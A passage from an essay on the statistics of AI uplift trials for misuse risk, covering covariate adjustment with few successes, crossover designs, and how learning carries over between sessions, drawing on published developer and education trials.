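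The penalty pulls every rate towards 50%, which reduces the difference in this example from 16 points to 15.4. Zhang, Liu and Chu (2025), in *Bias reduction in g-computation for covariate adjustment in randomized clinical trials*, simulated trials of 60 to 180 people and found that standardised estimates from Firth fits understated the treatment effect, most of all in small samples with many covariates. In a misuse trial, that means understating uplift. Their corrected versions removed most of the bias. These use each person's actual result for the arm they were in, predict only the result they would have had in the other arm, and slightly adjust the coefficients.

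### False positives and power with few successes

Even when the regression works, the confidence interval around a standardised estimate may be too narrow. Alene and colleagues simulated trials of 200 people and found that, with 40 covariates, the logistic coefficient exaggerated the treatment effect. The standardised estimate stayed almost unbiased, but its standard error was too small.

The usual variance formula measures how far each person's result lies from the model's prediction. These distances look too small when the model overfits, because it was fitted to the same results. *Improving Variance Estimation for Covariate Adjustment with Binary Outcomes* (Lee, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting each person's result from a model fitted to everyone else. The method is designed for trials that are small or have rare events, such as a trial of 250 people with a 2.5% success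 rate on placebo, or about three successes in that arm. Participants who are almost certain to fail add very little information, so the model can overfit even in a trial with hundreds of people.

Schnuerch and colleagues compared ten methods on 50,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings. With 30 people, several standardised methods gave far too many false positives. One of the worst used a formula that, according to Lee and colleagues, the FDA referenced in its 2021 draft guidance but dropped from the final version. Part of the excess may arise because that formula treats the participants' covariates as fixed, while the simulation drew new participants each time. Firth fits and one robust formula, from Liu and Xi, gave fewer false positives than intended. With 120 people, most methods had false-positive rates close to the intended 5%.

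Schnuerch and colleagues found that power was poor with every method they used. For a rise in success from 20% to 35%, power was about 10% with 30 people and about 60% with 150. The methods with the most power in the smallest trials also produced too many false positives. Schnuerch and colleagues did not simulate success rates near zero, where they expect the methods to differ more, so a trial with 5% completion would probably do worse.

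### Counting successes within strata

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test does not require a regression. It compares the number of successes in the AI arm of each stratum with the number expected if AI made no difference, then adds up the differences across strata.

Suppose a trial has two strata, 24 experts and 24 students, and half of each stratum uses AI. Six experts succeed with AI and two without it. Two students succeed with AI and none without it. If AI made no difference, we would expect half of the successes in each stratum to be in the AI arm, or four experts and one student. The AI arm has eight successes compared with an expected five.

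An exact version of the test gives a 3.0% probability that random assignment within the strata would put at least eight of the ten successes in the AI arm. Fisher's exact test, which ignores the strata, gives 3.6%. The gain from stratifying is small, but the stratified test needs no fitted coefficients, and a stratum in which nobody succeeds does not affect the result.

The usual version of the test uses an approximation instead of counting assignments. In the simulations by Schnuerch and colleagues, its false-positive rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size, and its power was similar to that of the more cautious standardised methods. An exact test that ignored the covariates had the least power, and the gap widened as the covariates became more predictive.

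Non-collapsibility doesn't affect the test's result, because if AI makes no difference in any stratum, it makes none overall. However, the test requires cutting the pre-test score into groups, which loses information, and it doesn't estimate the difference in success rates. A team that wants both a p-value and an estimate can report the standardised difference and get its p-value from a randomisation test, which the FDA also accepts with covariate adjustment. If a trial has only a few successes, the stratified exact test and the raw counts are safer.

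The Active Site team made a similar choice. It had preregistered an ordinary test of two proportions, which relies on a large-sample approximation, but switched to Fisher's exact test because there were so few successes. It made the switch before anyone knew which participants had used AI.

### Recording more than success

Researchers can often gain more precision by measuring a different outcome than by adjusting the one they have. Suppose the quality of people's work follows a normal curve and AI shifts everyone up slightly. If researchers record only whether each person passes, and half do, they keep 64% of the information in the full scores. If only 6.6% pass, they keep about 27%, so a 153-person trial is about as informative as one that scores 41 people in full.

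*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the loss of information about partial progress as a critical limitation when few people finish. Its preregistration included an intermediate milestone for each task, but the milestones came so late in the procedures that they did little to distinguish early progress from almost none. The researchers then divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each person got. The AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps. In a model of the furthest step reached, the estimated probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

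The time participants take to succeed is also informative. On the cell culture task, the AI arm succeeded about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), although the difference in success rate was not significant.

In a misuse trial, what may matter most is whether people finish, not how far they get. The paper argues that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually, which is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. A team can keep completion as the main outcome and specify a step-by-step score in advance as the more sensitive measure. That score varies among people who never finish, so a pre-test has far more variation to predict.

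## How does testing each person with and without AI gain power?

In a crossover trial, each participant works both with and without AI, so stable differences between people cancel out, including those that a pre-test would miss.

Testing each person with and without AI can greatly reduce the number of participants a trial needs, but this depends on the first session not affecting the second. Knowledge-heavy tasks often break that condition because people learn from them. The calculations here assume no carryover.

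### Balancing the order and the tasks

In the basic design, a computer randomly assigns half the participants to work with AI first and the other half to work without it first. The researchers also need two task sets, A and B, and each set should appear equally often with and without AI. That makes four groups, with 12 people in each if the trial has 48:

| Group | First session | Second session |
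|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A with AI | Set B without |
| 2 | Set B with AI | Set A without |
| 3 | Set A without | Set B with AI |
| 4 | Set B without | Set A with AI |

Suppose AI adds 1 point to everyone's score, and practice adds 0.5 points in the second session. People who start with AI do 0.5 points better with it, because practice helps their unaided session. People who start without AI do 1.5 points better with it. These two differences average 1 point, so the practice effect cancels. If set B is harder than set A, that difference cancels in the same way.

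The analyst has to average the uplift within each order, then average the two results. If 30 people start with AI and 20 start without it, averaging over all 50 people gives 0.9, while averaging the two orders still gives 1.0. *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* (Shi and Ye, 2024) proves that the average over orders is unbiased when nothing carries over, even if scores don't follow a normal curve and the uplift differs between sessions.

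A hacking study at Meta appears to have left out this balancing. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) recruited 62 employees, half of them specialists in offensive security. Everyone spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, a language model Meta released that year. The paper does not mention swapping the two challenges. With the model, non-specialists completed 22% more phases of the challenge and specialists completed 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant.

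Wan and colleagues list learning from the first session as a possible explanation for any difference, along with time pressure when the second session ran into people's meetings. With a fixed order, the estimate includes both effects. In the example above, a trial that always put AI second would report an uplift of 1.5 points, and recruiting more people would narrow the interval without correcting the error. Randomising the order would have taken almost no extra effort.

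The study may also have lost precision. It attributes the lack of significance among non-specialists to high variance in people's success rates, but comparing each person's results with and without AI removes the variance that comes from stable differences between people. The paper doesn't name its statistical test. If the test compared totals for the whole group, the study lost the main advantage of having everyone work in both conditions.

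### Where the saving comes from

Let rho be the correlation between one person's scores on two trial tasks, one done with AI and one without. If both scores have the same SD, the variance of the difference between them is

SD² + SD² − 2 × rho × SD² = 2 × SD² × (1 − rho)

The estimated uplift is the average of *N* such differences, so its variance is that figure divided by *N*. A parallel trial, in which each person works in one condition only, splits the *N* people into two arms of *N*/2. The two designs compare as follows:

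crossover variance = 2 × SD² × (1 − rho) / *N*

parallel variance = 4 × SD² / *N*

The ratio is (1 − rho)/2. The factor of 1/2 arises because every participant contributes to both averages, so each average rests on *N* people instead of *N*/2, however similar a person's scores are. The factor of 1 − rho comes from cancelling the stable differences between people.

If rho is 0.6 in the 50-person example, a crossover reduces the standard error from 0.57 points to 0.25 and the minimum detectable effect from 1.58 points to 0.71. Under the normal approximation, a crossover with a fifth of the participants, or ten people, would match the parallel trial. That approximation is inaccurate for so few people, and an exact calculation gives a minimum detectable effect of about 1.8 points.

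Rho may be lower than 0.6. It falls when graders are careless, when the two task sets suit different people, and when AI narrows the gap between weak and strong participants, as it did between education groups in the Argentine business experiment.

A pre-test adds little power to a crossover trial, in which each person is tested both with and without AI. The trial compares each person's two scores, and if the pre-test predicts both equally well, it can't predict the difference between them. It helps only when it predicts who gains more from AI.

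### Counting hours instead of people

The comparison so far flatters the crossover, because its participants work twice as long. A fairer rival is a parallel trial in which everyone also works two sessions. The first is an unaided task that serves as the pre-test, and the second is with or without AI. If this pre-test correlates with the outcome at *r* = rho, adjusting for it gives a variance of 4 × SD² × (1 − rho²)/*N*. Since 1 − rho² equals (1 − rho)(1 + rho), the ratio of the two variances simplifies:

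crossover ÷ parallel with pre-test = 1 / (2 × (1 + rho))

At rho = 0.6 this is 0.31, so the parallel trial needs 3.2 times as many people, not five times. The advantage is always between two and four times, however similar people's scores are. These are the numbers of people that a parallel trial would need to match a 50-person crossover:

| rho | Minimum detectable effect of the crossover | Parallel, no pre-test | Parallel, pre-test with *r* = rho |
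|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 143 | 130 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 200 | 150 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 250 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 500 | 180 |

A pre-test needn't take a whole session, though. With a half-hour quiz as the pre-test, a parallel trial could test nearly 100 people in the hours a crossover would take to test 50. If the quiz also has *r* = 0.6, that trial could detect an effect of 0.90 points, much closer to the crossover's 0.71.

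For equal hours, and a quiz that takes negligible time, the crossover's variance is (1 − rho)/(1 − *r*²) times the parallel trial's. The parallel trial therefore has the smaller variance whenever *r*² is greater than rho. For example, with a very good quiz (*r* = 0.7) and a modest rho of 0.4, the crossover's variance is 18% larger.

A crossover mostly reduces the number of participants needed, so it is most attractive when suitable people are hard to find. It also takes more of each participant's time. A planning trial with two-day sessions becomes a four-day trial, and anyone who leaves halfway provides no within-person comparison.

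### Why more tasks can't replace more people

Researchers who can't find more participants may be tempted to give each one more tasks. Suppose each person does *k* tasks with AI and *k* without. The difference between a person's two averages contains their own uplift, which varies from person to person, plus whatever task noise is left in the two averages. The variance of the estimate is therefore

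(variance of individual effects)/*N* + 2 × (task noise)/(*k* × *N*)

Only the second term has *k* in it. In the running example with rho = 0.6, a person's difference has a variance of 2 × 4 × 0.4 = 3.2. Say that 0.8 of this comes from individual effects, which means that uplift has an SD of 0.9 points across people, and that task noise has a variance of 1.2 per task. These are the minimum detectable effects:

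| Tasks per condition | 50 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.85 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 0.79 |

With 100 tasks in total, the smallest detectable effect is 0.71 points if 50 people each do one task with AI and one without, and 1.00 points if ten people do ten tasks each. Ten people can't match the 50 even with an unlimited number of tasks. The figures for ten people are also about an eighth too low because they are calculated from the normal curve.

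It is easy to miss this in the analysis, because a trial with ten people can produce hundreds of answers. Suppose a parallel trial has five people in each arm, and each of them answers 20 questions. If 30% of the variance in answers comes from stable differences between people, the variance of each arm's average is larger than it would be with independent answers by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

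The 200 answers carry about as much information as 30 independent ones. An analyst who treats them as independent gets a standard error 2.6 times too small, and would find a significant effect about 45% of the time even if the AI had none.

### Mixed models

The simplest correct analysis of a crossover takes one number from each person, the average with AI minus the average without, and analyses those *N* numbers by order. That works well when everyone does the same amount of work. When some people do more tasks than others, or the questions differ a lot in difficulty, researchers often use a mixed model instead:

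score = constant + uplift × AI + person's ability + person's own response to AI + task difficulty + noise

AI is 1 for a task done with AI and 0 otherwise. The model treats people's abilities, their responses to AI and the tasks' difficulties as random draws, and estimates how widely each of them varies. (Researchers who want to generalise beyond their chosen tasks also need a term for each task's own response to AI.)

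The term for each person's own response to AI is the easiest to leave out of the model, and leaving it out does the most harm. Without it, the model doesn't properly account for how much AI's effect varies between people, which adding more tasks can't reduce. With ten people and five tasks per condition, omitting the term shrinks the standard error from 0.36 points to about 0.24 and raises the false positive rate from 5% to about 19%.

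Zhang and colleagues describe a model of this kind for their analysis of what novices wrote. It has a term for each participant and each question, and an optional one for each participant's response to AI, which they dropped if the software couldn't fit the model. Dropping this term is common practice, and the fit often fails with few participants. But the term matters most in trials with few people and many questions.

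In their trial, ten people, mostly with backgrounds in the humanities and social sciences, worked through sets of biology questions over two months, alternating between AI and internet only from one task to the next. Another 47 people with scientific or technical training typically did one coding task each, in a single randomly assigned condition. The paper lists 15 participants per coding task, or seven or eight per condition, which is enough to detect an effect of about 1.45 SDs on one task. The listed allocation for the other sets implies that the ten people who alternated gave roughly 390 answers, nearly 90% of the trial's results.

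Alternating by a fixed rule helps over two months of work because slow changes, such as growing familiarity with the subject, affect both conditions almost equally. But the participants could work out which condition came next. They also took their tasks from a shared spreadsheet, starting with whichever set had the fewest completed tasks, so chance didn't decide which questions people answered with AI. A randomisation test relies on random assignment, which this part of the trial lacked, except perhaps in the choice of starting condition.

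The abstract describes the headline figure of 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies, but the results section labels its interval as one for an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to 3.5 times. At a starting accuracy of 5%, the interval's lower limit of 2.63 means about 2.4 times the accuracy. The result therefore still exceeds a doubling if the interval allows for how much ten people differ in their response to AI.

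### Randomising coding tasks one at a time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, went furthest in giving each person many tasks. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large public software projects. The developers listed real issues (pieces of work) from their own projects, and the team used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 246 issues averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Early on, the team tried assigning 25 issues in balanced blocks, but the developers' lists were too short for this to work.

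Before each coin flip, the developer forecast how long the issue would take with and without AI. These forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The analysis used the forecast without AI as its covariate:

log(time) = constant + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast)

Taking logarithms turns the effect into a percentage, which suits tasks that take anywhere from minutes to many hours. The forecast serves as a pre-test for each issue and also reflects how fast the developer works, which may be why adding a separate term for each developer explained very little more of the variation.

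Allowing AI made the work take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%. Becker and colleagues attribute the gap between these estimates to chance, since the issues with AI allowed were somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes compared with 106. That 9% difference in forecasts can't explain the whole gap. The rest may come from the logarithms, which give the longest issues less weight than a comparison of averages does.

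The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the log scale, so the trial could detect a slowdown of about 25% or a saving of about 20%. The developers had forecast a saving of 24%, and the economists and machine-learning experts the team asked had forecast nearly 40%, so the trial had enough power to detect the savings they expected.

It is harder to settle how far results from 246 issues apply beyond the 16 developers who worked on them. The main confidence interval treats the issues as independent observations. Intervals that allowed for correlation among each developer's results were similar, and one that resampled developers and then issues was somewhat wider. The paper argues that treating issues as independent is defensible because the developers weren't a random sample and the randomization was by issue. I agree if the conclusion is only about these 16 developers, since their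 average effect is then a fixed quantity and the variance in effects between developers doesn't add to the uncertainty. For a conclusion about experienced developers in general, the variance of the estimate has to include that between-developer variance, divided by only 16.

### When people won't work without AI

Participants in this design have to give up AI for half of their work, and by late 2025 many developers didn't want to. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered more than 800 issues, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

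METR calls these results an unreliable signal. Some developers declined to join because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some issues for the same reason, and one participant completed none of the issues randomly assigned to be done without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once while working on something else found it hard to say how long an issue had taken.

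If developers hold back the issues where AI would help most, the trial underestimates the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has 20 issues of equal length, and AI would halve the time on eight of them and save 5% on the others. The average saving is 23%. If the developer submits only four of the eight, along with the other 12, the trial measures 16%. Randomisation still gives a fair comparison for the issues in the trial, but half of those where AI helps most are missing. Adding more issues would not remove this bias if developers kept holding back the same kind. METR thinks its estimates are likely a lower bound on the true benefit, and that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

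METR lists randomising developers instead of issues as one alternative, so that each person uses AI for every issue or for none. Developers then have no reason to hold back particular issues, but they have more reason to refuse to join, and the trial loses power. In the running example, if each person did ten tasks in a single condition instead of five in each, the trial would need about nine times as many people for the same precision. Good forecasts would reduce that figure because they account for some of the differences between people.

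Asking people directly is much cheaper. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent estimated that AI made them work three times as fast. METR gives tentative reasons to doubt the size of these estimates. One is that its own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest changes in the value of their work. Developers in that trial estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, but it had slowed them down.

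METR is also considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and a return to tasks set by researchers. In most misuse trials, researchers already set the tasks, so participants can't withhold any. Participants can still refuse to take part or use a chatbot in the unaided session, and people who have just worked with AI may be more tempted to do so.

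## Which way does learning bias a crossover trial?

In knowledge-heavy work, such as researching a biology question or writing a protocol, what people learn in the first session of a crossover can make the estimated uplift too low or too high. The direction depends on what they learn with AI and what they learn without it.

### What people take into the second session

Period effects are changes between sessions that happen whichever condition participants start in. After one session, for example, participants know how long the tasks take and what graders reward, and they may be tired. If these effects change everyone's second score by the same amount, randomising the order cancels them, as it did with the half-point practice gain in the last section.

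Carryover is the part that depends on what people did first:

| What people carry over | Who carries it | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Facts and methods that the AI explained | Those who started with AI | Too low |
| Notes and drafts saved from the AI session | Those who started with AI | Too low |
| A habit of using the chatbot, despite the rules | Those who started with AI | Too low |
| Disappointment or impatience at losing the AI | Those who started with AI | Too high |
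| Search skills and background knowledge from working alone | Mainly those who started without AI | Too high |
| A better idea of what to ask the AI | Those who started without AI | Too high |

A crossover trial underestimates the benefit of AI if using AI first raises people's later unaided scores, and overestimates it if using AI first lowers those scores or if working alone first raises people's later scores with AI. Learning to prompt a chatbot causes little bias in a two-session trial, because people who learn this in the first session have no AI in the second. It matters more when participants alternate between conditions many times.

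Fatigue can also carry over between sessions. If a day of working alone is more tiring than a day with a chatbot, people who start alone will be more tired in their AI session, and the estimate of uplift will be too low.

Participants break no-AI rules often enough to take seriously. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) found that 35% of no-AI participants in its first pilot used AI anyway, and about 25% still did after a stricter warning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that students who had used AI while studying broke the rules more often on a later test that banned it.

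### Deriving the error

Let A be the amount by which a first session with AI raises a person's later unaided score, and B the amount by which an unaided first session raises their later score with AI. Both are relative to what the same person would have scored without a first session. Suppose people with no first session would average 5 points without AI and 6 with it, so the true uplift is 1 point.

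| Order | First session | Second session | AI minus unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | 6 (AI) | 5 + A (unaided) | 1 − A |
| Unaided first | 5 (unaided) | 6 + B (AI) | 1 + B |

The analyst averages the two differences, which gives 1 + (B − A)/2. In general:

estimate = true uplift + (B − A)/2

A practice gain of half a point adds 0.5 to both A and B, so it doesn't change the difference between them, which is all that matters.

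Now suppose that people who start with AI also remember enough of its answers to gain another point in the unaided session. Then A is 1.5 and B is 0.5. People who start with AI score 6 and then 6.5, so they do half a point worse with AI than without it. People who start alone score 5 and then 6.5, so they do 1.5 points better with AI. The average difference is 0.5, half the true uplift.

At rho = 0.6, the standard error of the 50-person crossover is 0.25 points, so the bias is about two standard errors. It reduces power to detect the one-point uplift from about 98% to 51%, and the 95% interval contains the true uplift in only about half of trials. Increasing the sample to 200 people halves the width of the interval but leaves the bias unchanged, so the interval contains the true uplift only about 2% of the time.

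In an extreme case, people who use the AI first do just as well without it afterwards, while an unaided first session adds nothing to later work with AI. A then equals the uplift, B is zero, and the crossover estimate is half the true uplift. A model that teaches people well therefore looks less useful in a crossover than one that gives equal help and teaches nothing.

### Why not always start without AI?

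A team might have everyone work unaided first, so that the AI can't teach them anything before the unaided session. This removes A from the problem but leaves all of B:

estimate = true uplift + B

If every participant works without the model first and with it second, a practice gain of half a point makes a useless model appear to give half a point of uplift. That false uplift would be statistically significant in about half of 50-person trials. If fatigue instead lowers second-session scores by half a point, it cancels out a real uplift of the same size.

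Randomising the order changes the bias from B to half the difference between B and A. This is usually smaller, but if people practise very little and remember a lot from the AI, the fixed order gives a more accurate estimate.

### The condition that counterbalancing needs

Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, state the assumptions behind a randomised order formally. They define carryover as the difference between a person's second-session score and the score that the same person would have had if the researchers had recruited them at that point, with no first session. In addition to the usual assumptions of a randomised trial, they need three conditions for the second session to give the true average uplift:

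1. **Equal carryover.** On average, an AI session changes a later unaided score by as much as an unaided session changes a later AI score. In the notation above, A = B.
2. **Ignorability in the second session.** Among people with the same characteristics at that point, how they would score is unrelated to which condition they are in.
3. **Parallel trends.** Any other change between the sessions shifts scores with and without AI by the same constant.

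The second condition can fail because of dropout, for example if weak participants do not return after a hard unaided session. Analysing only people who finished both sessions, and comparing each person's two scores, removes the resulting difference in ability but still misses whatever uplift the dropouts would have had. The third condition fails if the developer updates the chatbot between sessions, which raises scores with AI but not unaided scores.

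Ho and Min also prove that the standard regression, which pools both sessions, estimates a weighted average of the uplift in each. In the example with A = 1.5 and B = 0.5, the estimated uplift is 6 − 5 = 1 in the first session, which is correct, and zero in the second, where both groups average 6.5. When everyone completes both sessions and the regression has no other covariates, the two weights are equal, so the estimate is again 0.5.

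Researchers can't verify equal carryover before the trial. Measuring A directly would require people who come to the second session without having done the first, and a two-session crossover has none. Ho and Min therefore don't recommend the design for estimating average effects, though they accept that small populations and expensive recruitment sometimes leave researchers little choice.

Their own illustration gets the sign of the bias wrong. They imagine an opioid painkiller whose withdrawal causes severe pain, so people who take it first suffer badly in the placebo session, and they conclude that a crossover would find that the drug increases pain. By their own formula, the drug would instead look better than it is, because withdrawal makes the placebo session more painful. Disappointment at losing an AI system would likewise make the AI look better than it is.

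### Do people learn more or less with AI?

The direction of the bias depends partly on how much people learn while they use AI. Several randomised trials have measured this by giving some people AI in a first stage and then having everyone work without it.

A large trial of this kind took place at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms had four 90-minute mathematics sessions (PsyPost, *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*). Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, compared students who practised with a GPT-4 chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of solutions, or without AI. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), the ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but those students then scored 17% lower than the control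 group on an unaided exam. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam.

The harm can appear within minutes. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people in the AI group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar that had been given the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

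Part of that gap came from the exclusions. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but even weak participants could easily solve three with AI. The exclusions, which also covered failed attention checks, removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The second experiment screened people with an unaided pre-test instead. The gap in solve rates shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant. So the evidence that people give up after losing AI is weaker than the first experiment suggests. It may be weaker still for a crossover, because participants usually know in advance that they will lose the AI.

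Shen and Tamkin studied tasks more like those in an uplift trial. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Anthropic reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz taken without AI, while the control group averaged 67%. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding errors in code, and the control group had encountered and fixed more errors during the tasks.

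Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result. They had 210 undergraduates spend up to 35 minutes learning about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and writing an essay, with or without AI. On an unaided test immediately afterwards, students with AI access scored 6.3 percentage points higher than the control group, which answered 56.3% of questions correctly. The AI group was still ahead by a similar margin a week later. More rule-breaking in the AI group might account for some of the gain, although proctors watched the sessions.

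In the plan they registered in April 2025, Contractor and Reyes predicted that AI access would lower scores on both tests. If researchers who designed a trial to study learning could get the sign of the effect wrong, a team planning an uplift trial shouldn't be confident of predicting it.

How people use the AI probably explains some of the disagreement. Students in the trial by Contractor and Reyes mostly asked for explanations and seldom for drafts. In the programming trial, people who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39% on the quiz, and those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But these groups had only four and seven people, and participants chose their own approach.

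Comparisons based on how participants chose to use the AI can mislead. In the second fraction experiment, participants who said they had ignored the AI solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group. Both groups had worked through the problems in much the same way, so the 12-point difference probably reflects the kind of person who ignores an AI system. The same caution applies to the logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026). People who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute unaided, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't, but participants had decided for themselves whether to ask.

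In *Guidance Over Adoption* (Gallegos, 2026), all students on an econometrics course in Chile could use the same chatbot, and a random half received emails on how to use it as a tutor, with step-by-step reasoning and practice questions. The students who got the emails scored 0.21 SDs higher on the final exam. In an earlier trial on the same course, merely encouraging students to use the chatbot had made no detectable difference to midterm scores. Introductory training in an uplift trial could therefore change the carryover. If it teaches people to ask for explanations, they may remember more in the unaided session, which would make A larger.

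### What the learning trials leave out

None of these trials measures the difference between A and B. They compare A with P, the amount by which an unaided first session raises a later *unaided* score. For a crossover, the relevant quantity is B, the amount by which the same session raises a later score *with AI*.

If practice helps people equally whether or not they later have AI, then B equals P, and the results convert directly into an error. The crossover is off by half the learning effect, in the opposite direction. This is what it would mean for the running example, in which one SD is 2 points:

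| Trial | People | Unaided score after AI, compared with no AI | Error in the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 | −0.74 SDs | 0.74 points too high |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 585 | −0.20 SDs | 0.20 points too high |
| Bastani and colleagues | nearly 1,000 | −0.19 SDs | 0.19 points too high |
| Contractor and Reyes | 210 | +0.25 SDs | 0.25 points too low |

The Turkish trial's figure comes from a comparison by Contractor and Reyes, who searched for randomised trials with unaided tests and control groups without AI. Their nine estimates from four studies ranged from −0.19 to +0.42 SDs. The errors in the table are as large as many effects that researchers hope to detect in an uplift trial, and the largest is about three times the crossover's standard error.

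But practice probably helps people less when they have AI, since the AI can supply much of what practice would have taught them. In the Argentine business experiment, AI shrank the gap between more and less educated people, so what people already knew mattered much less with AI. The same may be true of what people learn in a first session.

Suppose that an unaided first session raises a later unaided score by 1.0 point (P) but a later AI score by only 0.3 (B), and that an AI session raises a later unaided score by 0.6 (A). A learning trial would show that AI harmed learning by 0.4 points, or 0.2 SDs, much like the trial in Turkey. Despite this harm, a crossover would understate uplift, because A is larger than B. The bias would be half the difference between them, or 0.15 points.

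People can learn less with AI than they would have learned alone and still know more than when they started. The crossover overstates uplift only if A is less than B. This is most likely when people copy answers without reading them, when losing the AI discourages them, or when working alone teaches them to judge what the AI tells them.

### Which error is worse in a misuse trial?

When a trial checks for a dangerous capability, understating uplift is usually worse than overstating it, because a developer might then release the model with weaker safeguards. Overstating uplift can also lead to needless restrictions on a useful model, and repeated false alarms could lead people to ignore a real danger.

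The more dangerous error also seems more likely in trials of planning and protocol writing. An AI system helps with these tasks largely by supplying facts and explanations, which people can remember or write down, so A could be large. Practice may add little to later work with AI, so B could be small. If people hand the task to the AI, both may be small and the crossover may be nearly unbiased. No published trial has measured A and B on such a task, so this is a guess about mechanisms.

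Carryover can matter even more when a developer judges uplift by a ratio, as Anthropic did when it set a threshold of double the control group's score. Suppose people would average 3 points without AI and 6 with it, a ratio of 2. Now suppose that in a crossover, what people learn from using AI first raises their later unaided scores by 1 point (A = 1), while working unaided first doesn't change their later scores with AI (B = 0). The AI average is still 6, but the unaided average rises to 3.5, because half the participants average 3 and the other half average 4. The ratio drops to 1.71.

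Developers also worry about the knowledge people keep, since an attacker who loses access to the model still has what they learned from it. In a crossover trial, that knowledge raises the unaided scores of participants who used the model first.

The ten novices in the trial by Zhang and colleagues alternated between conditions, so they had many chances to carry facts from one into the other. Facts remembered from the AI tasks can't have added more than about 5 percentage points to internet-only accuracy, which was itself only about 5%. Accuracy with AI was about 12 points higher, so retained knowledge could have hidden some of the uplift but not most of it. These figures don't limit the opposite error, since some of the accuracy with AI could reflect skills that people built up while working without it.

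## Can carryover be detected, washed out or designed around?

Carryover biases a crossover estimate by half of the carryover gap, B − A, where B is what working unaided first adds to a later score with AI, and A is what using AI first adds to a later unaided score. Researchers can try to measure the gap, shrink it with a pause or a change of topic, or choose a design in which it can't arise.

### Testing for carryover

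A crossover trial seems to provide the data needed to check for carryover. The analyst adds each person's two scores and compares the average totals between the two orders. Everyone works once with AI and once without, so both totals include the uplift. In the running example, the average total is 6 + 5 + A for people who start with AI and 5 + 6 + B for people who start without it, so the difference between the orders is the gap, A − B.

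In 1965 the statistician James Grizzle proposed building the analysis around this test:

1. Test whether the gap is zero.
2. If the result is not significant, assume there is no gap and use both sessions.
3. If it is significant, discard the second session and compare the arms on the first session alone, which carryover can't affect.

The weakness is the precision of the test. Subtracting one of a person's scores from the other cancels their stable ability, but adding the scores counts it twice. A total has a variance of 2 × SD² × (1 + rho), and comparing the average totals of two groups of *N*/2 people gives

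standard error of the gap = √(8 × SD² × (1 + rho)/*N*)

For 50 people with rho = 0.6, the carryover test has a standard error of 1.01 points. It would reliably detect only a gap between A and B of about 2.8 points or more, nearly three times the uplift the trial is trying to measure. When A is 1.5 and B is 0.5, the crossover underestimates a one-point uplift by half, and the test detects the gap only 17% of the time.

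Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, derive a more general version of this standard error and conclude that a team with a trustworthy carryover test doesn't need a crossover. If the two sessions are equally variable, the standard error of the gap is √(2 × (1 + rho)) times that of a plain first-session comparison, or 1.79 times in the running example. The test therefore has less power than the comparison it is supposed to make unnecessary, unless the gap is larger than the uplift. Detecting a one-point gap with 80% power would take about 400 people, which is enough to detect an uplift of 0.56 points from the first session alone.

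### Freeman's objection

Low power would matter less if Grizzle's procedure were harmless when nothing carries over. Peter Freeman showed in 1989 that it isn't. (He is not the David Freedman who criticised regression adjustment.)

The carryover test and the first-session comparison share data, so the same chance imbalance can distort both. Suppose chance puts more of the able participants in the group that starts with AI. Their higher totals look like carryover, so the analyst analyzes only the first session, where the same participants make the AI look helpful.

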